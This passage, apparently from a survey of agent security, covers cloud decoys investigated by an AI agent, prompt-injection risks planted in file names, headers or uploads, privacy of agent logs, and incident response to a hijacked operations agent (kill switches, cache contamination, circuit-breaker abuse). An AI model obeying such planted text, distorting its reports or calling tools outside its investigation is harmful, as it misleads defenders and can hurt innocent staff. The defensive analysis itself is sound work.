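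*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (July 2026) examines this risk in its own system. The decoy is a folder in Amazon's S3 file storage that no legitimate program has a reason to open. When someone opens it, the system groups the related CloudTrail events into a session. An agent then looks up the identity and files involved and writes a report.

The system fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions. In the tenth, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then downloaded one, and the system treated this as two unrelated incidents. The researchers could trace every claim in the reports to the evidence, but they scored the reports themselves and had no simpler system for comparison. Reports took four to five minutes. The researchers attribute three minutes of this to the period over which the system groups events, but elsewhere they give that period as 15 minutes, so the speed is uncertain.

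None of the ten intrusions contained a prompt injection, but an intruder could plant one in a file name or the User-Agent header. If the decoy accepts uploads, the intruder can also leave messages there for the investigating agent. A successful injection could distort the report or make the agent call tools outside its investigation. If the report triggered automatic repairs, an intruder might get the defender to revoke an innocent employee's key.

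The prototype groups events using only fields that AWS fills in, so an intruder can't disrupt the grouping with a crafted file name. It has no other protection against injection. The paper recommends shortening and escaping the intruder's text, marking it as data, and keeping the raw text out of the code that links sessions. AIOpsShield hides such text, but an investigator can't, because the text is evidence. According to the paper, the right test is whether the planted words appear in the report without changing what the agent does.

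Decoys control costs because the agent runs only when somebody touches one. The paper contrasts this with an agent that investigates every alarm. In an account that generates a million events a day, with a detector that raises an alarm for one event in 10,000, that agent would run about 100 times a day, and more often as the account grew. The paper didn't measure this difference. An intruder who recognises and avoids the decoys would also never trigger an investigation.

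### Private data and storage

A complete record of an agent's prompts also contains whatever its users and customers typed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel-booking agent books a flight correctly, but the monitoring system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the system masks before storage, and recording who views the logs.

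Masking makes alerts harder to judge, because an analyst who receives an alert without the suspicious text may be unable to tell an attack from a false alarm. Microsoft says its customers can decide whether alerts include suspicious parts of prompts and answers.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping the full text in a restricted store and putting keyed hashes, which can't be computed without a secret key, in the ordinary records. With ordinary hashes, someone who obtained the records could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The shop's operators would have the same problem if they used ordinary hashes to link delivery notes to the agent's trace, since many notes are short and easy to guess.

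Storing every prompt in full is also wasteful, because the agent sends its whole context to the model at each step. If each step adds r tokens, the inputs to n model calls contain this many tokens in total:

r × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

If an agent makes 20 calls that each add 2,000 tokens to the context, operators who log the full context every time would store 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are unique. They can avoid the repetition by storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash.

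The audit records are small, averaging 524 bytes per transfer. A run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a typical AWS price of $0.50 per gigabyte of logs taken in, so these records would cost about $250 a day, not counting storage of full text. Searching costs another $0.005 per gigabyte, so one search through ten terabytes costs $50, and automated monitors may search many times a day.

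He and Yu propose replacing text logs with compact records of what changed, such as a service going from "ready" to "degraded". These records averaged 18.4 bytes, 96.4% smaller than the 512.4 bytes for OpenTelemetry events in a common text format, but only about 41% smaller than the 31.2 bytes achieved by the best log compressor they tested. Their format also stores outsiders' text separately, away from the agent. None of the 50 injection attempts against each version of the system succeeded, but the main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. To adopt the format, a company would have to add new logging software to its services or to the machines that run them.

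### Responding to an alarm

Podala Narasimha recommends setting up a kill switch and having staff practise using it. This single action revokes an agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, cuts off its network access and reduces its running copies to zero.

Operators should revoke the agent's identity first, because this stops every copy of the agent and anyone using its credentials from another machine. The gateway has to reject the agent by name, since delegated tokens may otherwise work until they expire. In the shop, the operators should block the operations agent at the gateway and leave the tool server's account alone, because other agents also use that account.

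The next step is to isolate the agent's pod from the network. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the agent's identity and gateway access is enough to stop it even if its pod is still running, provided it has no other way to act. Operators therefore have time to copy the agent's context and files before they scale it to zero, since stopping the container first could destroy that evidence.

They can then look for places where the attack may have spread, starting with everything the agent wrote after it read the delivery note, including tickets, shared files and memories. Next, they can check the agents that read those items or accepted tasks from the hijacked agent. Searching for the note's exact words won't find paraphrases, so it helps if each memory records its source, as Podala Narasimha recommends. Memory stores should also let operators restore an earlier version.

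Before restarting the agent, the operators have to remove the delivery note from the logs it can read, or it may follow the same instruction again. Restoring the agent's files may not be enough, because models often keep a cache of the text they have processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which text from a cancelled step remained in the cache after a rollback and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. The operators should also cancel any outstanding approvals, because an agent that retries a task can sometimes use one approval several times.

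Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that automatically stops an agent after repeated refused calls and hands the incident to a human. It would react faster than a person, but an outsider could exploit it by planting text that causes enough refusals to disable the operations agent just when the shop needs it. A safer automatic response would be to remove the agent's permission to make changes but let it keep reading logs while a person decides whether to shut it down.
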